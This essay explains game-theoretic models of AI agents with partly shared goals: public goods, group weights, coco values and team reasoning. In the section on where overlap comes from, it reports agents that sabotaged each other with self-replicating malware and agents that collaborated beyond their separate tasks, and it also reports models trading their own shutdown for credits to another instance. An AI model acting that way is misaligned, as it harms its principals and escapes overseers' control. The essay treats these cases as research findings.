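# How to model groups of AI agents that share some of their goals

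## What does it mean for AI agents to share some goals but not others?

An AI agent is a program, now usually run on a large language model, that works towards a goal through a series of actions. It might edit a file, run code or send a message, then check the result and choose the next step. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, such as a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug or a firm whose agent answers customers' email.

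Companies now run many AI agents side by side, and these agents often have partially shared goals, meaning that they rank some outcomes the same way and others differently. For example, two coding agents in one firm both do better when the firm's test machine works, but each does better still if the other takes the time to maintain it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has terms for situations like this.

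Theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome such that the agent acts as if it maximised the expected value of that number (its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). This definition doesn't require the agent to have an inner life. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives the example of two agents that both care about how many bicycles there are in the world but have opposite utility functions, because one wants as many as possible and the other as few as possible. A utility function that assigns the same number to every outcome fits any behaviour, so, as the paper points out, it makes no false predictions but no useful ones either.

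### The shared test server

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each have their own coding task and run their tests on one shared server, which needs upkeep. Any agent can maintain the server, but doing so takes time and computing budget from its own task, a loss of 3 in arbitrary units. Each agent that maintains the server gives every agent, including itself, a benefit of 2.

An agent's private payoff is what it gains or loses itself, leaving out any concern for others. An agent that maintains loses 3 and gets 2 back, so its private payoff falls by 1. The other two agents gain 2 each, so the total for all three rises by 3. If k agents maintain, each of them gets 2k - 3, and each agent that skips gets 2k.

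| Agents that maintain | Payoff of each maintainer | Payoff of each skipper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | -1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | none | 9 |

This is a game in the technical sense. It has a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. An action is dominant if it gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the others do. If neither B nor C maintains, A gets 0 by skipping and -1 by maintaining. If one of them maintains, A gets 2 by skipping and 1 by maintaining; if both do, A gets 4 by skipping and 3 by maintaining. Skipping always gives A 1 more than maintaining, so it is dominant for an agent that counts only its private payoff.

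A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player can gain by changing only its own action. The server example has exactly one, in which every agent skips maintenance, because in any other combination an agent doing maintenance could gain 1 by stopping. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Going from no maintenance to full maintenance is a Pareto improvement, because it raises each of the three agents' payoffs from 0 to 3, but no agent gains by starting maintenance on its own.

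A change can raise the agents' total payoff without making each of them better off. Suppose A and B maintain the server while C skips, which gives them payoffs of 1, 1 and 4. If C starts to maintain it too, the total rises from 6 to 9, but C drops from 4 to 3, so the change is not a Pareto improvement. When interests partly diverge, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "conflict" for any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning any outcome that allows a Pareto improvement. By that definition, oddly, three agents that all neglect the server are in conflict, although none has done anything to another. The definition covers waste but not unfairness, so C is not in conflict with A and B when it lives off their work, at least as long as the agents cannot pay one another.

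In economics, the server is a public goods game. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) has language models play a version in which each of N players either puts a fixed amount c into a common pool or keeps it. The pool is multiplied by a factor r and split equally, so a player's payoff is r times the total contributions, divided by N, minus whatever that player put in. With N = 3, c = 3 and r = 2, this gives the server's numbers. The players face a dilemma whenever r is between 1 and N, the range that *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also uses. A contribution then raises the group's total payoff because r is above 1, but returns less to the contributor than they put in because r is below N. In larger groups, the difference between the contributor's return and the group's can be much greater. In the ten-player game of *Steering Emergent Behavior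 in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), a token in the pool returns 0.5 to its owner and 5 to the group.

Without C, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2023) describes this game using a cost c to the player who cooperates and a benefit b to the other player, where b is larger than c. With only A and B on the server, b is 2 and c is 1 after subtracting what a maintainer gets back from its own work.

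The dominance argument covers a single round and a player that counts only its private payoff. Actual deployments relax both conditions, so none of this yet predicts how real agents will behave. Huynh and colleagues had three language-model agents play ten rounds, with c = 10 and r at 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9; the r = 2.0 setting is the server example on a larger scale. Across their repeated games, which included a two-player prisoner's dilemma, cooperation varied with the incentives and the language of the prompt, and it gave way to defection towards the end. One would expect this late drop if part of the earlier cooperation depended on there being later rounds. The effect of language is harder to explain with any fixed utility function, since the payoffs were the same in English and Vietnamese.

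### From common interest to conflict

The server falls between two extremes. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes these as pure common interest, where whatever raises one agent's payoff also raises the others', and pure conflict, where one agent's gain always comes with another's loss. Everything in between is a mixed-motive game. Some definitions of the extremes are narrower. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reserves the cooperative end for agents with identical reward functions and usually models the adversarial end as a zero-sum game.

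The term "mixed-motive" comes from Thomas Schelling. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) quotes his explanation that the mixture is in the player's relation to the other player, who is both partner and competitor, though the player may be perfectly clear about its own preferences. Agent A on the server, for example, can rank every outcome. It values "B and C maintain, A skips" most, at 4, then full maintenance at 3, and so on down to maintaining alone at -1. B agrees with A that full maintenance is better than none, but disagrees about A's favourite outcome, which is worth only 1 to B.

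Mixed motives do not always produce a *social dilemma*, the narrower term for games, like the server example, in which individual incentives work against the group's objective. Suppose two agents must each choose a file format. Each prefers the format its own principal already uses, but both would rather match than not. Their interests diverge, but neither has anything to gain from shirking, so they only have to agree on a format.

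*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* cites a classification of the 144 simplest games, which have two players, two actions each, and only a ranking of the four outcomes. The overwhelming majority contain some common interest, but I would not rely on that figure, because it counts possible games rather than how often each comes up. The paper's argument about groups is better. With three or more players, some pair will typically have a reason to cooperate, if only against another player, so pure conflict is almost confined to two-player games. Machine-learning research has nevertheless focused disproportionately on conflict. About 10 to 15 per cent of the field's citations to multi-agent work went to papers on conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent in economics.

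### Where the overlap comes from

Copying is the least obvious source of partial overlap. A developer can start any number of instances of one model, with the same trained parameters, and give each a different task. One might expect such copies to agree about nearly everything. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions copies of a single base agent as the extreme case of a collective with coordinated goals. There is some support for expecting agreement in beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that instances of one base model tend to hold similar beliefs, although different contexts, or even separate runs of reasoning from the same context, can make their beliefs diverge.

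Much of what an agent pursues comes from its prompt, so instances of the same model can have conflicting goals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems* describes an experiment in which researchers told three instances of the same model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the agents tried to shut one another down and often went to extremes, including sabotage with self-replicating malware. A one-word difference in their instructions, the target language, was enough to set identical models against each other. The agents' interests were much closer in a different experiment, in which Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and an identical prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's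 findings.

But even an identical prompt does not guarantee an identical goal. If three copies, A, B and C, are each told to "finish your own task as fast as you can", they will disagree about who should maintain the server, because "your own" refers to a different task for each of them. The disagreement disappears if each is told to get all three tasks finished.

Goals also overlap when agents with different principals use the same resource. Better alignment, in the ordinary sense of an agent faithfully doing what its principal wants, does not remove the difficulty here. If A and B work for different companies that are partly partners and partly rivals, more faithful agents will reproduce that relationship more exactly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* therefore predicts that agents that serve their users well will both cooperate and compete, much as people do in human society. Radke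 and colleagues add that purely pro-social agents may be unattainable when different manufacturers design them. They study the problem in Cleanup, a simulated world that resembles the test server example. Agents earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, and cleaning earns no points.

Training can also give agents mixed motives, when developers teach them to help one another but score each agent individually. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives a similar example from football. Every player wants the team to win and, if the best strategy were known, would be content to play a part in it. If the club then adds a bonus for each goal a player scores, a forward has a reason to shoot even when a teammate is in a better position.

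The scoring rule determines how far agents share a goal. The LessWrong post *reward sacrifice in the hugging face incident may generalize* gives a hypothetical example of five agents that each submit an answer. If each agent's reward is the number of correct answers in the group, three correct answers earn every agent 3, including the two that failed, and an agent loses nothing by giving up its own answer to secure another agent's. If each agent instead earns 1 only for its own correct answer, it loses its whole reward by giving the same help. Intermediate schemes give the group's result some weight in each agent's reward. Anderson warns against dividing credit by each agent's apparent contribution, since this rewards agents for overstating their share and for hiding work that others might build on.

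An agent may also face one scoring rule in training and a different one afterwards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company trains agents to communicate when they work on a common task, but the agents in its July 2026 security incident had separate tasks and found their own way to collaborate.

### Wanting the same thing for different reasons

A, B and C all want the server to work, but they may not want this for its own sake. A may want it only because A's tests run there. Philosophers call a goal terminal if an agent pursues it for its own sake and instrumental if the agent pursues it as a means to something else. A group can share an instrumental goal even if its members' terminal goals have nothing in common.

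Agents with different final goals tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and self-preservation, because these are useful for almost any goal. Genewein and colleagues use the standard name for this tendency, instrumental convergence. A shared sub-goal is therefore poor evidence that agents share a final goal. Agents with the same sub-goal may agree, as when they all need a server to stay up, but they compete when they each want more of a fixed amount of computing time.

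The distinction matters most when circumstances change. Suppose A has maintained the server for weeks, either because it values the success of B and C or because it expects them to take their turn later. Its behaviour so far fits both explanations. Then A's task ends, and it no longer needs the server or benefits from anyone else maintaining it. If A was helping only in return for later help, it should stop. If it values the others' success enough to justify the effort, it should carry on. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) makes the same prediction about copies: an agent with terminal concern for its group should go on cooperating with a copy whose reward is opposed to its own, and an agent that cooperates only because copies share its goals should not. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests a possible third explanation, that some agents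 help because they have learned to treat messages they encounter as instructions. In that case, their sacrifices should depend on what is requested rather than on any estimate of what the group gains.

Perrault and Wilder tried to separate the motives in a simulated world where models earn credits to pay for their own upkeep and choose between packages that also affect another model. If a model gives more when future partners will see its choices, some of its generosity is probably instrumental. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave more credits under those conditions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed because it already valued most other models' credits as much as its own, so Perrault and Wilder attribute most of its cooperation to something other than instrumental motives. The credits were fictional, the setting was plainly artificial, and they warn that changing the framing can dramatically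 alter the behaviour, so I take this as a demonstration of the method more than as a finding about either model's character.

One of their results also raises a problem for the whole vocabulary, which depends on knowing where one player ends and the next begins. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown in return for 10,000 extra credits to another instance when the prompt called that instance its "continuation", but almost never when the prompt called it a "fork", although the two descriptions were otherwise the same. Perrault and Wilder interpret the difference as a sign of concern for others that grows with closeness. The model could equally be treating a continuation as itself, in which case the credits count toward its private payoff. Whoever writes down the payoffs for copies of a program has to decide which copies count as one player, a question that doesn't arise for three people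 sharing a server.

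## How can shared and private goals be combined in each agent's utility?

Once someone has decided which copies count as one player, the simplest model of partially shared goals keeps the agents separate and changes what each of them maximises. One part of an agent's utility is its own private payoff, and the rest depends on how its group does. The group weight, w, sets the proportions:

utility = (1 - w) × own private payoff + w × mean private payoff of the group

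An agent with w = 0 counts only its own payoff, and an agent with w = 1 ranks outcomes by the group's average. Each agent still chooses its own action, so dominance and Nash equilibrium work as before, with utilities in place of private payoffs. The average has to use private payoffs. If it used utilities, A's utility would depend on B's, which would depend on A's, and the formula would count the same concern several times.

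### When maintaining the server pays

Maintaining the test server lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 on balance and raises each of the others' by 2. If the group is all three agents, its mean payoff rises by 1, so the maintainer's utility changes by -(1 - w) + w, or 2w - 1, which is positive when w is above 1/2. This holds whatever the other two do, so above 1/2 maintaining is dominant and the dilemma disappears. The switch is abrupt, since three agents with w = 0.49 all neglect the server and three with w = 0.51 all maintain it.

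Now suppose that A and B form a team and give C no weight. When A maintains, A loses 1 and B gains 2, so the team's mean rises by only 1/2. A's utility changes by -(1 - w) + w/2, which is positive when w is above 2/3. An agent with w = 0.6 would maintain the server for a group of three but not for a pair.

The smaller team needs the larger weight because the group's mean includes the agent's own payoff. In a pair, half of w falls on A's own payoff, while in a group of three only a third does. Maintenance gives every other agent 2 for each 1 the maintainer loses, so it raises the maintainer's utility once more than a third of the agent's total weight is on other agents' payoffs. A w of 2/3 in the pair puts exactly a third on B, and a w of 1/2 in the group of three puts a sixth each on B and C. With n agents on the server, all in the group, the threshold for w is n/(3(n - 1)), which falls towards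 1/3 as n grows. If the formula used the mean payoff of the *other* members, the threshold would be 1/3 at every size, so a value of w is hard to interpret without knowing which mean it multiplies.

If A and B are above 2/3 and C has no concern for anyone else, A and B maintain, while C, which is outside the team, skips and does best.

### Self, team and system

The credo model of Radke and colleagues adds a third part. Each agent has a weight ψ on its own reward, φ on its team's mean reward and ω on the mean reward of the whole system, and the three weights add up to 1:

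utility = ψ × own reward + φ × team mean + ω × system mean

Suppose A and B are a team on the server. A's maintenance changes the self, team and system parts of its utility by -1, 1/2 and 1. With weights ψ, φ and ω on those parts, maintenance raises A's utility when φ/2 + ω is greater than ψ. If A puts 0.4 on itself and the remaining 0.6 on the team, it skips maintenance, because 0.3 is less than 0.4. If it splits the 0.6 evenly between team and system, it does the maintenance, because 0.45 is greater than 0.4.

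Radke, Larson and Brecht tested the model in 2023 on small neural networks that learned from scratch by reinforcement learning, a method that makes actions more likely when reward follows them. The credo weights shaped the reward, but the networks never observed the weights. All agents in a run had the same weights. The researchers varied the weights in steps of 0.2, which gave 21 combinations.

In one set of runs, 25 agents in five teams of five played the prisoner's dilemma using deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the long-run reward of each action. Each agent knew its partner's team but not which member of that team it was playing. Cooperating gave the partner a reward of 5 and lowered the cooperator's own reward by 1, 2 or 3. Combining these three reductions with three values for the chance of meeting a teammate gave nine environments. Agents learned to defect when they counted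 only their own reward, and to cooperate with everyone when they counted only the reward of the whole system.

The fully team-focused agents cooperated more than their weights would lead one to expect. If v is the chance of meeting a teammate, b the benefit and c the cost, such an agent's average gain from cooperating is v(b - c)/2 - (1 - v)c, according to the derivation in the paper's appendix. (The simplified condition in the main text scales this term wrongly relative to the other two.) With b = 5, c = 1 and v = 0.2, the gain is -0.4. By this formula, defection is the better choice in eight of the nine environments, yet team-focused agents learned to cooperate in five. At the values just given, nearly all of them cooperated even with members of other teams, whose rewards they did not share. Radke and colleagues suggest that strong positive feedback from playing teammates, together with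 less variable rewards, led the agents to cooperate with non-teammates too.

The other set of runs used Cleanup, the environment with apples and a dirty river, with six agents in three teams of two. These agents learned with proximal policy optimisation, a common method that limits how much each update can change an agent's behaviour.

| Weights (self, team, system) | Mean reward per episode | What the agents did |
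|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 230.3 | four cleaned, two picked apples |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 305.5 | two cleaned, four picked |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 299.4 | two cleaned, four picked |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 249.8 | fewer than two full-time cleaners |

Agents that put a weight of 0.2 on themselves and the rest on the system earned 33 per cent more than agents that put all their weight on the system. Fully self-interested agents earned the least. When agents put all their weight on the system, the cleaners gained so much from the two pickers' apples that they had little reason to try picking, so the population stayed in that arrangement. It is a coincidence that the server's threshold of 2/3 lies between the team weights of 0.6 and 0.8 where the change occurred, because the two worlds have different payoffs.

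Radke and colleagues also report high equality in the best settings, but they measure it on rewards after the credo weights have mixed them. Their measure, the inverse Gini index, is 1 when everyone receives the same reward and lower when rewards are uneven. On the server, when A and B maintain and C skips, the private payoffs are 1, 1 and 4, which gives an equality of 2/3. If every agent has w = 1, each values that outcome at 2 and equality becomes 1, although C's task still gains four times as much as A's. This matters if the agents have different principals, who would presumably care about the private payoffs.

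### Why sharing everything can make learning worse

In Cleanup, agents meant to maximise the group's average reward achieved a lower average than slightly selfish agents because they had not learned how to maximise it. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) traces this failure to credit assignment, the problem of working out which action caused a reward.

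Sharing rewards can both help and hinder credit assignment. A lone learner in Cleanup may never discover that cleaning matters. If it has a teammate in the orchard, it receives some of the reward from the teammate's apples while it cleans, and learns to keep cleaning. But in a team of n, an agent that picks an apple keeps only 1/n of its value, and its reward depends more on what the others do as the team grows. Radke and colleagues prove that the shared reward converges to the average as team size increases, and eventually carries no information about any one agent's behaviour.

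Their experiments fit this account. In a toy world where one location switches on a reward that agents collect at another, a single agent got 25.2 per cent of the best possible reward and a pair got 66.5 per cent, with diminishing returns from adding more agents. Teams of two or four agents did best in Cleanup. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, and two of those three mostly worked on the same stretch of river. Each of these runs had a single team of all the agents, so a larger team also meant a more crowded world, and the Cleanup figures can't fully separate the effect of team size from that of crowding.

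Radke and Tilbury (2023), in *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, let agents adjust their own weights. Six Cleanup agents began with all their weight on the system, and a second learning process in each agent changed its weights every 96 episodes. Their mean reward was 320, compared with 264 for agents whose weight stayed on the system. Agents that were permanently team-focused did slightly better. In the one run described in detail, the agents developed different weights, and one switched from cleaning to picking after a period of giving more weight to itself and its team. Radke and Tilbury call the result preliminary because they ran only four trials. They also doubled the length of training because a newer version of the same software library had slowed learning.

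So the experiments show that full sharing can be a poor training signal, but not that it is a poor goal. An agent that could already work out the effects of its actions would not need to learn from the shared reward how much it had contributed. In the server example, three such agents with w = 1 would get the highest total, 9. A language-model agent that reads the payoffs in its prompt is closer to this kind of agent, although a developer who trains such agents on a shared reward could still have the credit-assignment problem.

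### The common part and the opposed part

Splitting the game into two parts also shows what w does. In a two-player game, the common part gives both players half the sum of their payoffs in each outcome, so their interests coincide. The opposed part gives each player half the difference between their own payoff and the other's, which is positive for one player and negative for the other. The two parts add up to the original payoffs. When only A and B use the server and A alone maintains it, the payoffs are -1 for A and 2 for B. The common part is 1/2 each, and the opposed part is -3/2 for A and 3/2 for B.

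In a two-player game, an agent with group weight w has a utility equal to the common part of its payoff plus (1 - w) times the opposed part. Raising w therefore reduces the conflict without changing the common interest. If A starts maintaining, the common part rises by 1/2 and A's opposed part falls by 3/2, so maintaining raises A's utility when 1 - w is below 1/3. This is the same as w being above 2/3, the threshold already found for the pair.

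Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, use the split to calculate what two players should each receive if they can sign binding agreements and pay one another. Each player's cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, is the best result in the common part plus the minimax value of the opposed part, which is what the player can guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimize it. The paper gives the example of two hot-dog vendors who can each sell at a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80, and who divide the customers equally if they choose the same place. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and make $300 and $100. Their total is highest, at $680, when vendor 1 goes to the beach and vendor 2 goes to the airport. The common part is then worth $340 to each vendor, and the opposed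 part is worth $100 to vendor 1 and −$100 to vendor 2, so their coco values are $440 and $240. To reach these amounts, vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $160 of the $600 it earns at the beach.

This differs from giving the vendors a group weight because their goals remain private, and a side payment replaces concern for each other. In the server game, A and B each have a coco value of 1, and neither pays the other because the game is symmetric. If only A can maintain the server, the value is 1/2 each, and B pays A 3/2 for the work.

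The solution requires enforceable agreements and players that are indifferent to risk. The split works for more than two players, since each player's payoff is the group's mean plus a deviation from it, but Kalai and Kalai's longer paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), points out that the minimax value does not extend in the same way. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) defines a value for any number of players that agrees with the coco value for two.

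*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) objects that the split does not separate the strategic part of a game, which affects players' choices, from the rest. Suppose maintaining the server still reduced the maintainer's payoff by 1 but no longer helped anyone else. Self-interested agents would face the same choice as before, yet the common part would favour neglect instead of maintenance. The objection is right about self-interested agents, but if an agent cares somewhat about others, their gains affect its choices, and the split keeps track of those gains.

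### Social value orientation

Psychologists measure how much people weigh others' payoffs with social value orientation, which they express as an angle. In the standard test, a person answers six questions, each offering nine ways of dividing points between themselves and someone else. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, give the formula:

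angle = arctan((mean points for the other - 50) / (mean points for oneself - 50))

Someone who averages 85 points for themselves and 50 for the other scores 0°, and someone who averages 85 for both scores 45°. The test classes a person as altruistic above 57.15°, prosocial from 22.45° to 57.15°, individualistic from -12.04° to 22.45°, and competitive below -12.04°. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes competitive agents as maximising the gap between their own payoff and others'. A group weight between 0 and 1 cannot represent that goal.

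Roughly, the tangent of the angle is the weight on others divided by the weight on oneself. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) extends the idea to larger groups by using the mean payoff of everyone else. By that definition, maintaining the server raises an agent's utility only if its angle is above about 26.6°, so an agent near the bottom of the prosocial range would still skip it. The label for a given w also depends on group size. An agent with w = 1 gives its own payoff the same weight as each other member's. Its angle is 45° in a pair, which is well within the prosocial range, but about 63° in a group of three, which the test calls altruistic.

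Language models make different choices when they are assigned selfish or prosocial orientations. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* assigned such orientations to models playing Port of Mars, a game about keeping a shared habitat running. The selfish players asked for more than they offered in trades far more often than the prosocial ones did. Saponara and colleagues gave eight models profiles consisting of real people's test answers, then had them play a game in which two players take turns either passing or ending the game by taking 75 per cent of a growing pot. If both players pass to the end, they get nothing in one version and split the pot evenly in the other. Models with more prosocial profiles generally took the money less often. The profiles also brought the models' choices closer to those of human players, reducing the average error by 25 per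 cent in the first version and 36 per cent in the second.

That result is weaker than it sounds. In the version that ends with nothing, a coin flip matched the human choices better than six of the eight models did. The best match in the other version came from GPT-5.4 Mini, one of three models that mostly failed a comprehension test on the game. Every model also ran with its reasoning switched off. The models have evidently learned that generous people pass, but this doesn't show that they were weighing the payoffs.

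### Where a fixed weight breaks down

A weighted sum makes sense only if the agents' payoffs are on the same scale. Multiplying an agent's utility function by a positive number does not change the behaviour it describes, but it changes the group's mean. If B's payoffs on the server were ten times as large, A's maintenance would appear to give B 20 instead of 2, and A's threshold in the group of three would fall from 1/2 to 1/8, even though B would behave the same way. Radke and colleagues avoid the problem by giving all their agents identical reward functions, and Kalai and Kalai by measuring everything in money. Agents that work for different principals have no such common unit, and a principal might gain by overstating what its agent has at stake.

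The weight may also depend on the partner. In Perrault and Wilder's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol was willing to accept shutdown for a "continuation" but rarely for a "fork", which is hard to describe with one number. A modeller can use a separate weight for each ordered pair of agents, but three agents then need six weights and 45 agents need 1,980. With that many weights, the model could fit almost any pattern of help after the fact.

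The size of the stakes raises a similar difficulty. Multiplying every payoff on the server by 1,000 leaves the threshold at 1/2, so an agent that gives up 1 to help the group should give up 1,000 just as readily. The formula also ignores how a total is divided. With w = 1, an agent is indifferent between payoffs of 3, 3 and 3 and payoffs of 9, 0 and 0. Fairness and reciprocity each require another term. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, notes that one can merge such concerns into an agent's utility, but that keeping them explicit may matter for building agents. A developer who has stored only the final sum cannot later tell which part of it was concern for others.

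Inferring the weights from behaviour is even harder. A single choice gives only a bound. If the model is right, an agent that maintains the server has a w of at least 1/2. Varying the cost narrows the range. Raising the cost from 3 to 4 raises the threshold to 3/4, so an agent that maintains the server at 3 but not at 4 has a w between 1/2 and 3/4. But cooperation can also mislead an observer. In the credo experiments, where the researchers set the weights, team-focused agents cooperated with outsiders, and an observer would have wrongly inferred that their rewards put weight on the whole system.

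Asking the agent isn't a reliable substitute. When Saponara and colleagues gave their eight models the standard test with no assigned profile, the scores changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. GPT-5.4's score went from self-interested to prosocial when the prompt asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. On average, the scores were unrelated to how the models then played.

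Even an agent that cooperates consistently may not be putting weight on anyone's payoff. Istrate describes agents that judge each action by what would happen if everyone took it. Such an agent maintains the server because it would get 3 if everyone did and 0 if no one did. At the original cost of 3, it behaves like an agent with w = 0.6. If the cost rises to 5, it still maintains the server, because it would get 1 if everyone did, but the agent with w = 0.6 stops. Maintaining the server at that cost requires a w above 0.9.

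## What changes when agents reason as a team?

An agent that judges an action by what would happen if everyone took it doesn't consider what the others are likely to do. A team reasoner goes further by asking what the group should do and then doing its part, which may differ from everyone else's.

*Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) presents team reasoning as a chain of inferences. An agent first identifies with a group, meaning that it sees the group as a single unit pursuing a single objective. A team utility represents that objective by giving each outcome a number. The agent then finds the joint plan, with one action for each member, that has the highest team utility, and carries out its own part. The basic version assumes common knowledge of the group's objective, its best plan, and the fact that every member identifies with the group. This means that all the members know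 these things, know that the others know them, and so on.

An agent with a group weight still chooses the best reply to what it expects from the others. Team reasoning replaces this best-reply step. On the test server, both approaches lead to maintenance, since full maintenance has the highest total and agents with w above 1/2 also maintain. They lead to different choices in a game that looks trivial.

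### The Hi-Lo game

Suppose agents A and B must each choose a data format without consulting each other. Hi is the better format, but each format is useful only if both agents choose it. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B chooses Hi | B chooses Lo |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Hi | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses Lo | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B chooses Lo, A gets 1 by choosing Lo and 0 by choosing Hi. "Both Lo" is therefore a Nash equilibrium, although both agents would prefer "both Hi". No group weight w removes this equilibrium, because the two agents get equal payoffs in every cell. The group's mean therefore equals each agent's own payoff, and w drops out of the formula. Gold and Sugden consider two other kinds of concern for others, which don't remove the equilibrium either. A dislike of inequality makes no difference when payoffs are always equal. A wish to return kindness makes no difference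 because an agent that answers Lo with Lo is already doing as much for the other as it can.

A best-reply reasoner would choose Hi if it thought the chance q of B choosing Hi was above 1/11, since 10q is then greater than 1 - q. That threshold is low, but to estimate q, A has to predict B's choice, which depends on what B expects of A. If they know only the payoffs and that both of them are rational, a shared expectation of Lo would confirm itself just as a shared expectation of Hi would. A team reasoner doesn't need q, because it looks for the best of the four joint plans, which is "both Hi", and does its part by choosing Hi. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) makes clear that this argument for choosing Hi is conditional on the agent identifying with the group.

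People have no trouble with the game. Gold and Sugden mention an unpublished experiment by Nicholas Bardsley in which 54 of 56 Dutch students chose the better option when it paid ten times as much as the other, and 54 chose it when the ratio was only 10 to 9. This is weak evidence for team reasoning, because someone who expects the other player to choose at random will also choose the better option. Gold and Sugden object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't have to assume imperfect rationality to explain such a simple game. Their objection to the theory is fair, but it doesn't show how the students were thinking.

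The problem also arises outside games of pure common interest. Gold and Sugden describe a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 8 and mutual defection gives each 6, while a lone defector gets 10 and the cooperator 0. If both players care only about the average, they value these outcomes at 8, 6 and 5. This turns the game into a version of Hi-Lo, in which mutual defection is still an equilibrium. The server's maintainers avoid this problem because each adds 3 to the total whatever the others do. When one agent's effort is worth little without the others', agents who care only about the group can still end up in the worse equilibrium.

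### When several plans are equally good

Gold and Sugden's steps lead to a choice only if one plan beats all the others. Istrate discusses a puzzle in which twenty agents may each submit their name for a prize, and an agent wins only if nobody else submits. There are twenty equally good plans, one for each possible winner, and agents that cannot communicate have no way to coordinate on the same one. If they must all use the same strategy, their best option is to each submit with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38 per cent chance that anyone wins. Copies of one model with identical prompts would face the same problem unless something, such as identification numbers, distinguished them.

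A team can sometimes do better by choosing a lower-paying option that is easier to coordinate on. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, describe experiments by Bardsley and colleagues in which two players tried to match on one of four options. Three options paid 10 for a match and the fourth paid 9, and the players could distinguish them only by what they paid. A player who expects the other to choose at random should pick a 10, which is worth 2.5 on average, against 2.25 for the 9. But two players who both aim for a 10 will match only a third of the time, for an average of 3⅓, while two who both choose the 9 are sure to get 9. A team reasoner should therefore choose the 9, so this game, unlike Hi-Lo, can separate team reasoning from a best response to a player expected to choose at random.

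The results in Amsterdam favoured team reasoning, but those in Nottingham favoured the simpler account. Bardsley and colleagues suspect that other tasks in the sessions influenced the players, since the Amsterdam players also had to pick the odd one out from sets of words. If so, some of the apparent team reasoning may have been a habit carried over from that word task.

### When some agents may not be on the team

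So far every agent has known that the others reason as a team. Suppose instead that A and B are each in team mode with probability p, independently of each other. Each can move its work to a new system or stay on the old one. If both move, each gains 10. If only one moves, it loses 8, and the one that stays gains 2 because it has the old system to itself. If neither moves, both get 0. An agent that isn't in team mode plays safe and stays.

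Bacharach's version of the theory, which Gold and Sugden call circumspect team reasoning, covers this case. The agents in team mode know p, and they choose the best plan for whichever agents turn out to be in team mode. The plan "move" has these possible results:

| Agents in team mode | Probability | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| both | p² | 20 |
| exactly one | 2p(1 - p) | -6 |
| neither | (1 - p)² | 0 |

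Multiplying each total by its probability and adding the results gives

expected total = 20p² - 12p(1 - p) = 32p² - 12p = 4p(8p - 3)

This is positive when p is above 3/8. The total is 0 if both agents plan to stay, and the expected total is -6p if only one plans to move. So when p is above 3/8, the best plan for the team is for both agents to move.

An individual reasoner compares its own expected payoffs, which are 10p - 8(1 - p), or 18p - 8, for moving and 2p for staying. Moving is better only if 16p is greater than 8, that is, if p is above 0.5.

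Between the two thresholds, a team reasoner moves even though moving lowers its own expected payoff. At p = 0.4, an agent in team mode expects -0.8 if it moves and 0.8 if it stays, but the plan's expected total payoff is 0.32. The agents that aren't in team mode receive more than this total, because they collect 2 whenever the other agent moves alone.

Giving agents a group weight of 1 would not produce the same result as team reasoning. Suppose that, with probability p, each agent has w = 1 and chooses its own best reply, and otherwise stays, as before. If such an agent expects a partner of its own kind to move, moving raises the expected total by 32p - 6, so it moves whenever p is above 0.1875. At p = 0.3, both can keep moving because each expects the other to, even though the expected total is -0.72 and they would do better if both stayed. If each expects the other to stay, however, neither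 moves, even at p = 0.9. Team reasoners avoid both outcomes because they compare whole plans.

The example assumes that an agent outside team mode always stays. But an individual reasoner that knew p would also move if p were above 0.5. The assumption makes more sense in Bacharach's theory, where an agent learns how likely others are to think as a team only by coming to think that way itself.

### What brings an agent into team mode

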